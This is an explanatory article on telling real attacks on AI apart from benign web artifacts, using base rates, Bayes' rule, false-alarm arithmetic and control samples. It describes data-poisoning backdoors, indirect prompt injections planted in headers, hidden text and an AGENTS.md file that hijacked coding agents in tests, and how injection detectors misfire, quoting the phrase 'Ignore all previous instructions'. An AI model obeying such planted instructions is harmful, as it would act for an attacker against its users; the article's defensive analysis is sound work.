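# Base rates and benign explanations when judging whether an artifact is an attack on AI

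## From a strange artifact to a claim of attack

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of web pages. Products built on these models also fetch pages to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anyone who can publish a page can therefore try to influence a model, and security researchers look for such attempts.

They usually find an artifact, which is a technical trace that an analyst can observe, such as a file, a header, a tag, hidden text or an odd string of characters. It may be part of an attack, but it may also be a setting that a web designer copied from a template years ago, a joke, or a site owner's protest against AI companies. These can look the same from the outside. Concluding that an artifact is part of an attack takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The steps are easier to follow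 if you know roughly how a web page reaches a model.

### Three routes into a model

A page can reach a model through its training data, through a search that the system runs while answering a question, or through an agent, a program that uses a model to act on a computer and reads pages as it works. AI companies use different programs to fetch pages for these routes, so a site can refuse training and still have its pages used in answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses ClaudeBot to gather pages for training, Claude-SearchBot to improve search results and Claude-User to fetch a page when a user's question calls for it. The browsers in which Claude carries out tasks use the name Claude-Agent. OpenAI similarly has GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, and warns that a site's rules for robots may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the visit.

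Training is the slow route. A developer, or a public archive such as Common Crawl, copies the page, and a later training run adjusts the model to predict text like it. Data poisoning means placing material where it will enter a model's training data in order to change the model's behaviour. The attacker might want to bias the model's answers whenever some subject comes up, or to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger.

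Planting a backdoor can take very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included documents that each combined some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so the larger amount of clean text did not prevent the attack. But the experimenters put the documents into the training set themselves, while an outsider would have to get them past a crawler and any later filtering. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published some months earlier, called poisoning difficult to mount in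 the real world. Its documented cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from new input after release.

Retrieval works faster. The system searches, puts the pages it finds next to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. An attacker here wants a citation, a recommendation or a repeated falsehood, and may need no trick at all: on a topic with few reliable sources, a data void, the search returns whatever somebody has published. Others do try tricks. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found pages carrying a notice to AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. The motive can be plain commerce. Microsoft sketches an invented case in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier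 on an assistant's advice, having forgotten clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post weeks before. (Accusations of "LLM grooming", the alleged mass publication of propaganda for models to absorb or cite, as in the case of the Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites, can concern training, retrieval or both.)

An attacker who targets an agent can try to make it send private data somewhere, install a program or delete files, rather than just produce text. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text in outside content and may follow it as an instruction. This can also distort answers based on retrieved content. NIST attributes the weakness to a design flaw in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model can treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction from the user. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's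 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may work without the user typing anything.

Data poisoning requires control over something a developer will train on, and indirect prompt injection requires control over something a model will read while in use. The same web page can be both, so a hidden sentence on it does not show which attack its author intended, or whether the author intended an attack at all.

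### The artifacts

Eight kinds of artifact come up again and again.

- A robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website and lists what automated visitors may fetch. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* explains that it accepts separate rules for each named visitor. These rules are crawler directives, which is to say requests, and a visitor can ignore them.
- A sitemap is a machine-readable list of a site's pages that helps search engines find them.
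- Page metadata consists of tags in the page's code that describe the page, such as its title, its summary or the picture that appears when someone shares a link.
- Structured data restates the content of a page in a fixed format for search engines, for instance that the page is a recipe and the dish takes forty minutes.
- An HTTP response header is a line of information that a web server sends ahead of the page, such as the file type. Site operators can invent headers of their own, and browsers do not display them.
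- Text hidden by styling is present in the page while the design keeps it out of sight: white letters on white, a one-pixel font, a position off the edge of the screen.
- A token is the unit, often a word or part of one, into which software cuts text before a model processes it. Some tokens are rare and some have special functions, and a string that resembles one can alarm an analyst.
- An invisible character is a character code that shows nothing on screen. Some of them control where lines break or how letters join.

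Headers, metadata, structured data, sitemaps and text hidden by styling all have ordinary uses, but Khodayari and colleagues also found instructions for AI systems in them. The location of a text therefore does little to distinguish an attack from routine use, and a judgment has to rely more on the wording. Wording can also mislead. When Google searched Common Crawl in 2026 for phrases typical of prompt injection, most of the simple phrase matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection.

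### Six claims in one headline

A report that "attackers are poisoning AI" makes up to six claims at once.

1. Existence: the artifact is really there.
2. Audience: its intended reader is a machine.
3. Placement: someone put it there deliberately.
4. Purpose: that person meant to harm or deceive an AI system or its users.
5. Actor: a named person, group or government did it.
6. Effect: it worked.

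The easiest claim to establish is that the artifact exists. This requires a dated copy of everything the server sent, including headers, and preferably a second copy fetched by someone else. Speed matters because pages change. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages from their collection in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had recorded in visible-type page elements were no longer there. The owners may have edited the pages, or the servers may have given automated browsers a different version.

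A claim that an artifact was written for an AI needs either explicit wording ("if you are an AI") or a location that people never see. Location is the weaker evidence, because site owners were writing for other machines, such as search engines and link previews, long before chatbots.

To judge placement, the analyst has to know who could write to that spot. Khodayari and colleagues sort their cases into text from the site's operator, text from contributors such as employers posting jobs, and text from users in comment threads. A plugin or a hosting company can also add material without the site's owner noticing. Useful evidence includes edit histories, server settings, the publishing software's default output, and the owner's answer to an email. Analysts would do well to email owners more often.

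Most overclaiming is about an artifact's purpose. Google's scan found pranks, advice to AI summarisers about what context to add, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a smaller number of instructions to steal data or wipe a machine. Google judged that pages with orders to delete every file on a computer mostly came from individual site authors who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. Harmful wording makes a harmful purpose more likely, but establishing that purpose takes further evidence, such as a working payload, a false statement that the author knew to be false, or records of planning.

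Attribution, the judgement of who is responsible, needs evidence from outside the artifact, such as shared servers, accounts, payments or registration records. Analysts state it with a level of confidence. Researchers disagree about what repeated wording in the artifacts themselves shows. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint held that templates shared across domains "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases, but wrote that their data does not show coordination. The second reading is safer because people often copy snippets from each other, and a popular blog post would leave the same pattern as a toolkit.

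Showing that an artifact had an effect requires a comparison between a model exposed to it and the same model without it, plus a clear definition of success. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports that poisoning 0.1% of the training text made an agent carry out an attacker's command on roughly 92% of trigger tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), explains that the experimenters drew 32 samples for each test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of producing the command in a single run, the score would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³², and a score of 92.7% would need a *p* of only about 8%. If some prompts always triggered the command and the rest never did, the single-run average would also be 92.7%. The backdoor is real in both cases, but the score alone doesn't show that it worked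 in 92% of runs.

One of the six claims can be well supported even when those before it are not. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained an order for an AI coding agent to install a software package already known to be malicious. The harmful purpose is about as clear as it ever gets. Yet Forever Security could not work out how the file got into the folder, and it stopped the agent before any code ran, so the attack had no effect on that customer. Similar files hijacked two commercial coding agents in the company's tests, which is evidence about what could have happened.

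Google's scan searched an archive of saved web pages. Such a search can establish that a text exists and who its audience is, and it can support some guesses about the text's purpose. SecurityWeek described the scan as a search of website snapshots for known injection patterns, with Gemini and human reviewers removing false positives. TechForge (2026), however, opened its story by stating that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". The scan could not establish that effect, because Google did not observe any company's agent reading the pages.

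### A licence notice in a header

Suppose an analyst finds that a small website's server sends a header named X-AI-License, with a few lines of terms for AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues counted 59 cases of such headers across 32 hosts. Their search relied on phrases typical of prompt injection, so it would probably have missed a header containing only a plain licence.

An analyst can confirm in a minute that the text exists, and the header's name more or less shows who it is meant for. The evidence for placement looks strong too. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as a genuine instruction without checking further, because such phrases are very unlikely to occur in standard web protocols. That is a fair rule for deciding whether the text is an instruction to a machine, but it doesn't show whether the site's owner or the owner's hosting company wrote it. To find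 out, the analyst would have to ask, or look at other sites on the same host.

It is harder to tell from the header alone whether its author wanted to inform, annoy or damage. Khodayari and colleagues print some of the licence wordings they collected, without matching them to particular headers. One combines "Ignore all previous instructions" with a Creative Commons licence and a ban on scraping by corporations. Another contains a request for random numbers and a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site thereby gives up all their intellectual property to the public domain. The first reads like a copyright notice with an internet catchphrase added at the front. The second includes a little sabotage, though perhaps only against uninvited visitors. Site owners also have an ordinary reason to address AI systems. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has recognised a machine-readable signal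 for "no AI training", which follows a draft from the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards.

There is almost no evidence about the actor. A domain registration might name the site's owner, but that by itself would not identify an attacker, and similar wording on other hosts might have been copied.

The evidence of effect is no stronger. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages to summarise, each in four forms. According to their description, only the raw server response included headers. Models followed the planted instruction in 0.2% of those runs, or two or three out of 1,300. About a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, mostly because the input was too long. The test also didn't measure whether a licence notice serves its purpose. A notice against training succeeds if a company leaves the page out of its training data, which an outside analyst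 can't observe.

The analyst can report that the server sends licence terms meant for AI systems, and that somebody probably set this up on purpose. Beyond that, the benign default applies, which is the working assumption that an artifact has an ordinary cause until evidence distinguishes between the possible explanations. This assumption does not show that the header is innocent, and it is not a reason to let a model obey it. If the next version of the header included an instruction for AI systems to email their access keys to a stranger, a licence notice would not explain that, and the analyst would have to drop the assumption.

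## Base rates and the arithmetic of false alarms

An analyst who finds a licence notice in a header starts by assuming it is benign. How much evidence it should take to abandon that assumption depends on how rare attacks are and how much more often the artifact appears in attacks than elsewhere. Bayes' rule combines these two factors.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The most convenient version of the rule is:

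posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before anyone looks at the artifact. If one site in 1,000 is hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 999, which is the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the artifact if there is an attack, divided by the probability of finding it if there is none. The posterior odds are the odds of an attack given the artifact. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

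Textbooks usually state Bayes' rule in terms of probabilities: P(attack | artifact) = P(attack) × P(artifact | attack) ÷ P(artifact). The same equation holds with "no attack" in place of "attack". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(artifact), the overall frequency of the artifact, and leaves the odds form.

Suppose 60% of hostile sites contain hidden text, and so do 3% of harmless ones. Hidden text is then 20 times as common on hostile sites, so the likelihood ratio is 20. If one site in 1,000 is hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the posterior odds are 20 to 999. A site with hidden text therefore still has only about a 2% chance of being hostile.

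An artifact with a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, however odd it looks, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against an attack. An analyst who has studied only hostile sites knows how often the artifact appears on them (60%) but not how often it appears on harmless sites (3%), so cannot calculate the ratio. Analysts can multiply the ratios for several artifacts only if the artifacts occur independently of one another, both among hostile sites and among harmless ones. If one search-marketing plugin produces both the sitemap and the structured data, finding both is hardly more informative than finding either alone.

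### Axelsson's security officer

Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection software, which reads a network's logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the limiting factor is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

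Axelsson's paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99, which means a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson remarks that this result often surprises people, himself included.

In the computer version, a small hypothetical installation has a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day each affect 10 records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. If the software catches every attack and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms are still right. But if the false alarm rate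 rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are right even with perfect detection. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the officer then gets 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

The detection rate barely matters here, because harmless records outnumber hostile ones by 50,000 to 1. Axelsson compared the requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies in the model were educated guesses, and real attacks vary in size. The advice to judge a false alarm rate against the number of attacks you expect to find still holds, because even a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms per million harmless records.

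Axelsson took research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

### Scanning 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions aimed at AI readers on 9,676 of about 1.2 billion web pages from Common Crawl, or roughly 8 per million. On the same pages, a detector that caught 99% of these instructions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pages would raise about 9,600 true alarms and 1.2 million false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. At a minute per alarm, checking them would take one person about ten working years.

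The odds form gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 99% ÷ 0.1%, or 990, which is strong evidence, but the prior odds are only about 1 to 124,000. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 8 per million, the same as the base rate.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is, if anything, a generous assumption. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors over 7,504 short passages of ordinary text from software documentation, business emails and web pages. The lowest false alarm rate was 0.1%, and most of the detectors had rates above 3%.

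The page count is a minimum, however. The scan looked for 3,963 known phrases and variants, so it could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or inside images. Common Crawl also misses pages behind a login, and a site could show its instructions only to particular AI agents. The table shows what share of alarms would be correct if the true number of pages were 10 or 100 times higher and the detector still caught 99% of them.

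| Pages with instructions | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms | 8 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,676 (the count) | 0.8% | 7% | 50% |
| 96,760 (10 times) | 7% | 44% | 91% |
| 967,600 (100 times) | 44% | 89% | 99% |

For half of the alarms to be right at a 0.1% false alarm rate, the scan would need to have missed more than 99% of all instructions. That isn't impossible, but the pages it missed presumably have unusual or disguised wording, and a detector is unlikely to catch 99% of those.

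The real scan did much better than the imaginary detector. Its phrase list matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 9,676 (48%) were genuine, and the false alarm rate was about 9 per million. The rate was this low because an exact phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" is very rare on ordinary pages. However, the scan missed instructions that used other words, and nobody knows how many there were. The success rate was also lower when counted by host. Of the 999 hosts with matches, only 285 (29%) had a confirmed instruction.

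*Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers*, a post on the blog trackr.live, applies the numbers to a single company. An agent that fetches 20,000 random pages a day would meet well under one affected page a day. The rate is about one every six days, so with a 0.1% false alarm rate the company would deal with about 120 false alarms for each affected page. The post also warns against adding to the Common Crawl total the extra cases that Khodayari and colleagues found in the same study through two search services for internet-connected machines. They searched those services for suspicious phrases, so including these cases makes affected hosts look about seven times as common as they are.

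An instruction to an AI is not necessarily an attack. Across the study's sources, only ten pages tried to make a model reveal its hidden prompt or leak secrets. Even if all ten came from Common Crawl, that is less than one page per hundred million. A detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce more than a million false alerts alongside those ten pages. An analyst needs the base rate for the specific claim they want to make, and the rate for data theft is about a thousand times lower than the rate for "text addressed to a machine".

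### Which population?

So far the prior has come from the whole web, but an analyst rarely examines a random page. The page might be on a news site, use a particular publishing system, and have an owner already linked to earlier propaganda. Each of these groups of pages has its own base rate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

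The choice of reference class can decide the outcome. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 sites overall, 1 in 1,000 news sites and 1 in 2 known propaganda sites attack AI systems. Hidden text with a likelihood ratio of 20 then has a 0.02% chance of being an attack using the rate for all sites, 2% using the rate for news sites and 95% using the rate for known propaganda sites.

These rates are made up, but measured rates also differ between populations. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of embedded instructions among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp increase beyond rank 100,000. Rates were elevated for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, even among some of the more popular sites, and comparatively low for banking and air travel.

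A narrower reference class is usually better because it reflects more of what the analyst knows, but it can become so narrow that nobody has counted the cases in it. For example, "pro-government news sites in Serbian that launched last year and use this template" might have four members.

The reference class also has to match the accusation. A site with a record of propaganda is more likely than most to deceive its human readers, but that doesn't show how often such sites target language models. The 1 in 2 above would have to be a rate of attacks on AI, and an analyst who uses the rate of propaganda instead has assumed the conclusion.

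Changing the reference class also changes the likelihood ratio. An open robots.txt file might be somewhat more common on propaganda sites than on the web at large. But if every site on a publishing system gets the same file by default, the ratio within that system is 1 and the file is worthless as evidence. Analysts can also count evidence twice. If researchers put a site on a list of propaganda outlets partly because of its strange sitemap, the sitemap is already in the prior and should not raise the odds again.

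### Correct alarms with harmless causes

People use "false positive" for two different events. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch over an organisation's networks. The title comes from one interviewee, who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false and said they still had to look at them. One survey participant reported 1 real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200.

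When the interviewers asked what people meant by a false positive, most of these alarms turned out to be what one incident responder called benign triggers, in which the rule matches exactly what it should but the activity has a legitimate reason. For instance, a rule for outdated versions of Java keeps finding them at companies that have knowingly kept them. Another customer sold furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table.

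The distinction helps explain a disagreement in the field. An earlier interview study found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem, whereas 14 of the 20 people in this survey agreed that their tools produced them frequently. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that a high rate of benign triggers doesn't mean the tool is broken. But they used a convenience sample, so their results can't be used to estimate how common benign triggers are across the industry.

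Most web artifacts that alarm threat researchers would count as benign triggers. A scanner that reports an open robots.txt file or hidden white text on a white background is correct, so a more accurate scanner would report them just as often. The analyst lacks knowledge of the site. One team in the interviews was puzzled by a huge amount of unusual network traffic, as were the networking staff who sat next to them, until they found out that someone had deployed a new security tool without telling anyone.

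Incentives favor raising an alarm. Analysts who work for outside customers described pressure to pass on anything suspicious, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. Researchers who publish threat reports probably feel similar pressure, since an odd header that turns out to be harmless doesn't get much coverage.

But constantly dismissing alarms is also dangerous. In 2013, a security tool at the US retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

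### Injection detectors on harmless text

Companies that build AI agents increasingly put a small classifier in front of the model to block text that looks like a prompt injection. These classifiers have had trouble with harmless sentences that contain words attackers often use.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test for false alarms called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attack prompts and ordinary prompts, picked out words that were unusually common in attacks, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences around them. People then checked the sentences. The set has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two or three trigger words. Each of the four open-source detectors they tested scored below 60% accuracy, which means it wrongly flagged more than 40% of these harmless sentences. One detector flagged a question about whether it was all right to ignore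 a warning in one's own code.

Newer models do much better on the same sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false alarm rates from 0% to 10.6%. For several models, the rate grew with the number of trigger words. Granite, the worst, went from 1.8% with one to 10.6% with three. A 0% rate is not enough to show that a filter works, since one that never flags anything would also score 0%. Developers have had the test since 2024, so good scores may partly come from tuning models to it.

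False alarms become a problem again with harder material. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes 1,472 harmless prompts, most of which discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600. Their best detector had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, of nearly 0.99 on the main test, but it wrongly flagged 31% of the 872 public prompts. Moving the threshold didn't solve this, because the detector gave most of its false alarms a very high probability of being attacks.

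In the main test the detector caught nearly all attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, a likelihood ratio of about 80. With the security-related prompts as the comparison, the ratio drops to about 3. A simple keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts, so a match on a security blog would be evidence against an attack of that kind. Shire and Kim stress that they designed these prompts to provoke errors, and that the rates don't predict how a detector would perform in normal use. The rates do apply fairly directly to a researcher who scans pages about AI security.

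Agents mostly read tool outputs, such as calendar entries and database records. Liu replayed the correct steps of tasks from two agent benchmarks, which produced 339 and 1,533 tool outputs that were harmless by construction. The share of these outputs flagged by the fifteen detectors ranged from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web passages but 30% of the outputs in the first benchmark and 67% in the second. The 30% rate would have blocked 69% of the first benchmark's tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task. PIGuard, a 2025 detector designed to reduce trigger-word errors, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

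The best detectors in Liu's tests had almost no false alarms on tool outputs and caught most of the planted attacks. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had false alarm rates below 1%. But in *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long documents, a detector listed as Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 75% of inputs in a paper-review task and 41% in a résumé-screening task. Two other detectors flagged every document in both tasks, harmless or not, and another flagged nothing. A detector's published false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it will wrongly flag a new kind of text.

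None of these samples is large enough to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for scanning the web. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model had no false alarms on the 1,872 tool outputs. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*, here 0.16%. That upper limit is 200 times the 8 per million at which half of a web scan's alarms would be correct. Showing a rate that low would take about 375,000 clean pages with no false alarms.

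Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is an even worse guide when attacks are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which entrants tried to hijack an email assistant. In the first phase 0.8% of submissions fully succeeded, and in the second 0.3% did. A program that predicted every submission would fail would be more than 99% accurate but never detect a successful attack.

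### Base rates go out of date

The prior changes as attackers and site owners change their habits. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This increase matters for tracking the threat, but it makes little difference when judging a single artifact. If all instructions to AI readers became 32% more common, the share of correct alarms in the worked example would rise from 0.8% to about 1%.

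Of the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in the Internet Archive, 93% already had an instruction three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. So a count from last quarter is probably still usable for most purposes, but one from several years ago is out of date.

Changes in the likelihood ratio will probably do more damage. Attackers can read the same lists of suspicious phrases as defenders, and once they stop writing "ignore all previous instructions", the phrase becomes less common in attacks. Meanwhile, it has become an internet joke, and more site owners are addressing AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as to refuse permission to train on their content. Both trends lower the ratio, so a match that was decent evidence in 2024 may be weak evidence now. Axelsson described a related effect in a US military-funded test of intrusion detectors, where detection rates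 fell sharply for attacks the systems had not seen before.

Re-measuring with the same phrase list makes two years comparable, but the count will fall if attackers merely change their wording. One way to find the attacks the list misses is to run a second detector that works on a different principle and read the pages on which the two disagree. Another is to sample from populations where attacks are common enough to turn up. Both are more practical than reading a random sample of the pages the first detector passed, because at 8 affected pages per million, a reader would go through about 124,000 pages to find one.

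## Control samples from ordinary sites and files

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst needs to know how often the artifact appears on harmless sites. Epidemiologists solve the equivalent problem with a case-control study. They take people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), and compare how many in each group had some exposure, such as a long flight. For a web artifact, the cases are sites involved in an attack, the controls are ordinary sites, and the exposure is the artifact. Vasek and Moore (2014) used this design in *Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise*, with hacked web servers as the cases.

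### Setting up the comparison

Suppose an analyst finds zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen, in a small news site's articles and suspects someone is using them to hide messages to AI systems.

Before opening any other site, the analyst should write down what counts as a match: which character codes, how many, whether they must be in the article text or can be anywhere in the page's code, and how many pages to check per site. The more features the analyst examines, the more likely an ordinary site is to look odd. If 100 independent features each occur on 1% of ordinary sites, an ordinary site has a 63% chance of showing at least one. A vague definition is just as bad, because the analyst can interpret it so that only the suspect site matches.

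The controls should resemble the suspect in whatever might produce the artifact innocently. Publishing systems insert characters of their own, and some languages, such as Persian, need zero-width characters to display words correctly. Sectors have their own habits, old sites carry leftovers from earlier software, and popular sites tend to have more staff to clean things up. In shared hosting, the provider keeps more control over configuration (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017, *Herding Vulnerable Cats*), so an odd header may come from the provider. The analyst should draw at random from the sites that match on these points.

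Both groups then need to be examined with the same tools and settings, in the same week, and over the same number of pages, to avoid what epidemiologists call detection bias. Suppose 1% of pages on every site contain a zero-width character. Checking one page per control will find the character on about 1% of controls, while checking 250 pages of the suspect site will find it with a probability of 92%.

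A person has to judge whether a hidden sentence is an instruction, a quotation or a leftover, and that person shouldn't know which group the sentence came from. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file, and Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that consistency between them was low. Some also received background information about the suspect. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*, those who heard of a strong motive found the most incriminating material, and those who had reason to think the suspect innocent found the least. An analyst can reduce the problem by shuffling the items, removing site names and logos, and showing labellers only the passage with some text around it. This won't always work, since the text itself may give the site away.

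At least two people should label the same items separately and publish how often they agreed. Khodayari and colleagues divided their candidates between two reviewers, cross-checked a random 200 entries from each, and settled disagreements by discussion, but their account of the procedure doesn't include the rate of agreement before discussion.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

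kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is rare. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who judged whether 60 dogs were fit to breed, based on each dog's left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But both passed nearly every dog, so chance would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77. They recommend also calculating agreement for each category, which in the original data was 94% for passes and 22% for fails. Since attacks are rare, the figure to look at is agreement on the "attack" label.

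### Four kinds of control

Matched sites show whether the artifact is unusual among similar sites. Three other kinds of control address questions that matched sites can't answer.

An earlier copy of the same site from a web archive has the same owner and language, and usually the same subject. If a copy saved in 2016 already has the zero-width characters, nobody put them there to manipulate ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. If they first appear in a later copy, the evidence is less conclusive. The site may have changed its publishing system that month, so the analyst should check whether other sites that made the same switch also gained the characters. Archives have gaps. The Internet Archive also adds its own code to the pages it displays, so the analyst should use the file as originally saved for the comparison.

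A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference. In *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) mention air pollution studies that look at deaths on the day before the pollution. Pollution can't have caused those deaths, so if they appear to rise with it, something else is distorting the data. For a website, the analyst picks a feature that an attacker has no use for. Non-breaking spaces are a reasonable choice because they often arrive when someone pastes text from a word processor. If the suspect site also has far more of these than the control sites, its editors probably paste a lot of text, and the zero-width characters may have come in the same way.

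Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for this kind of test in *Negative controls and how to use them*. For a website, this means that the attack must not cause the chosen feature, and the feature must be open to the same distortions as the artifact. The colour of the site's logo meets the first condition but not the second, since pasting text doesn't change it, so comparing logos would not help here. Bots and colleagues also advise deciding in advance what result will count as "no difference".

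A positive control is a planted case that the method should find. In one laboratory example from Hunter and colleagues, researchers are looking for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film, and they also test an antibiotic they know will stop it completely. If the film grows anyway, they can't rely on the results for the other compounds. The web analyst can put zero-width characters into some test pages and run them through the same tools. Some programs that extract text from web pages remove invisible characters, so a count of zero may only mean that the software deleted them. The planted cases should include some that are hard to detect, such as a single character deep in a long article.

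### None of 300, and 12 of 300

Suppose the analyst checks 300 matched controls and none has the characters. The true rate among such sites could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 sites with no cases would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate.

Statisticians call this shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*, the rule of three. It is the same one that put a limit on Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to doctors and surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided *n* is above 30.

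The rule assumes that the sites are independent and that the method misses nothing. If the 300 controls belong to 30 owners who each use one template on all their sites, the analyst has only about 30 independent observations, and the bound is 10%. If the tools caught only half of the planted test cases, the bound for 300 independent sites doubles to 2%.

Even if the rate in the control samples is below 1%, the likelihood ratio may be low, because it also depends on how often attacks use zero-width characters. If every attack of this kind uses them, the ratio is at least 100. If only one attack in 20 does, it might be as low as 5.

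Suppose that 12 of the 300 controls, or 4%, have the characters. Even if every attacker used them, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25. If one site in 1,000 is hostile, a ratio of 25 gives the suspect site about a 2.4% chance of being hostile. Because of sampling error, 12 of 300 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 7%, which puts the ceiling somewhere between 14 and 50. The analyst can calculate the ceiling without data on attackers, which are usually missing. The suspect site can't supply those data. If the analyst noticed it because of its zero-width characters, their presence is not evidence of how often attackers use them.

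### Matching on the wrong variable

Matching controls to cases on everything can hide a real signal. Rothman (2006), in *Thrombosis after Travel*, discusses a Dutch study of blood clots that used the patients' partners as controls. Couples tend to travel together, so a plain comparison would have made long journeys look safer than they are, and the investigators had to correct for this in their analysis. More generally, Rothman argues that matching on something related to the exposure biases the result towards finding no effect.

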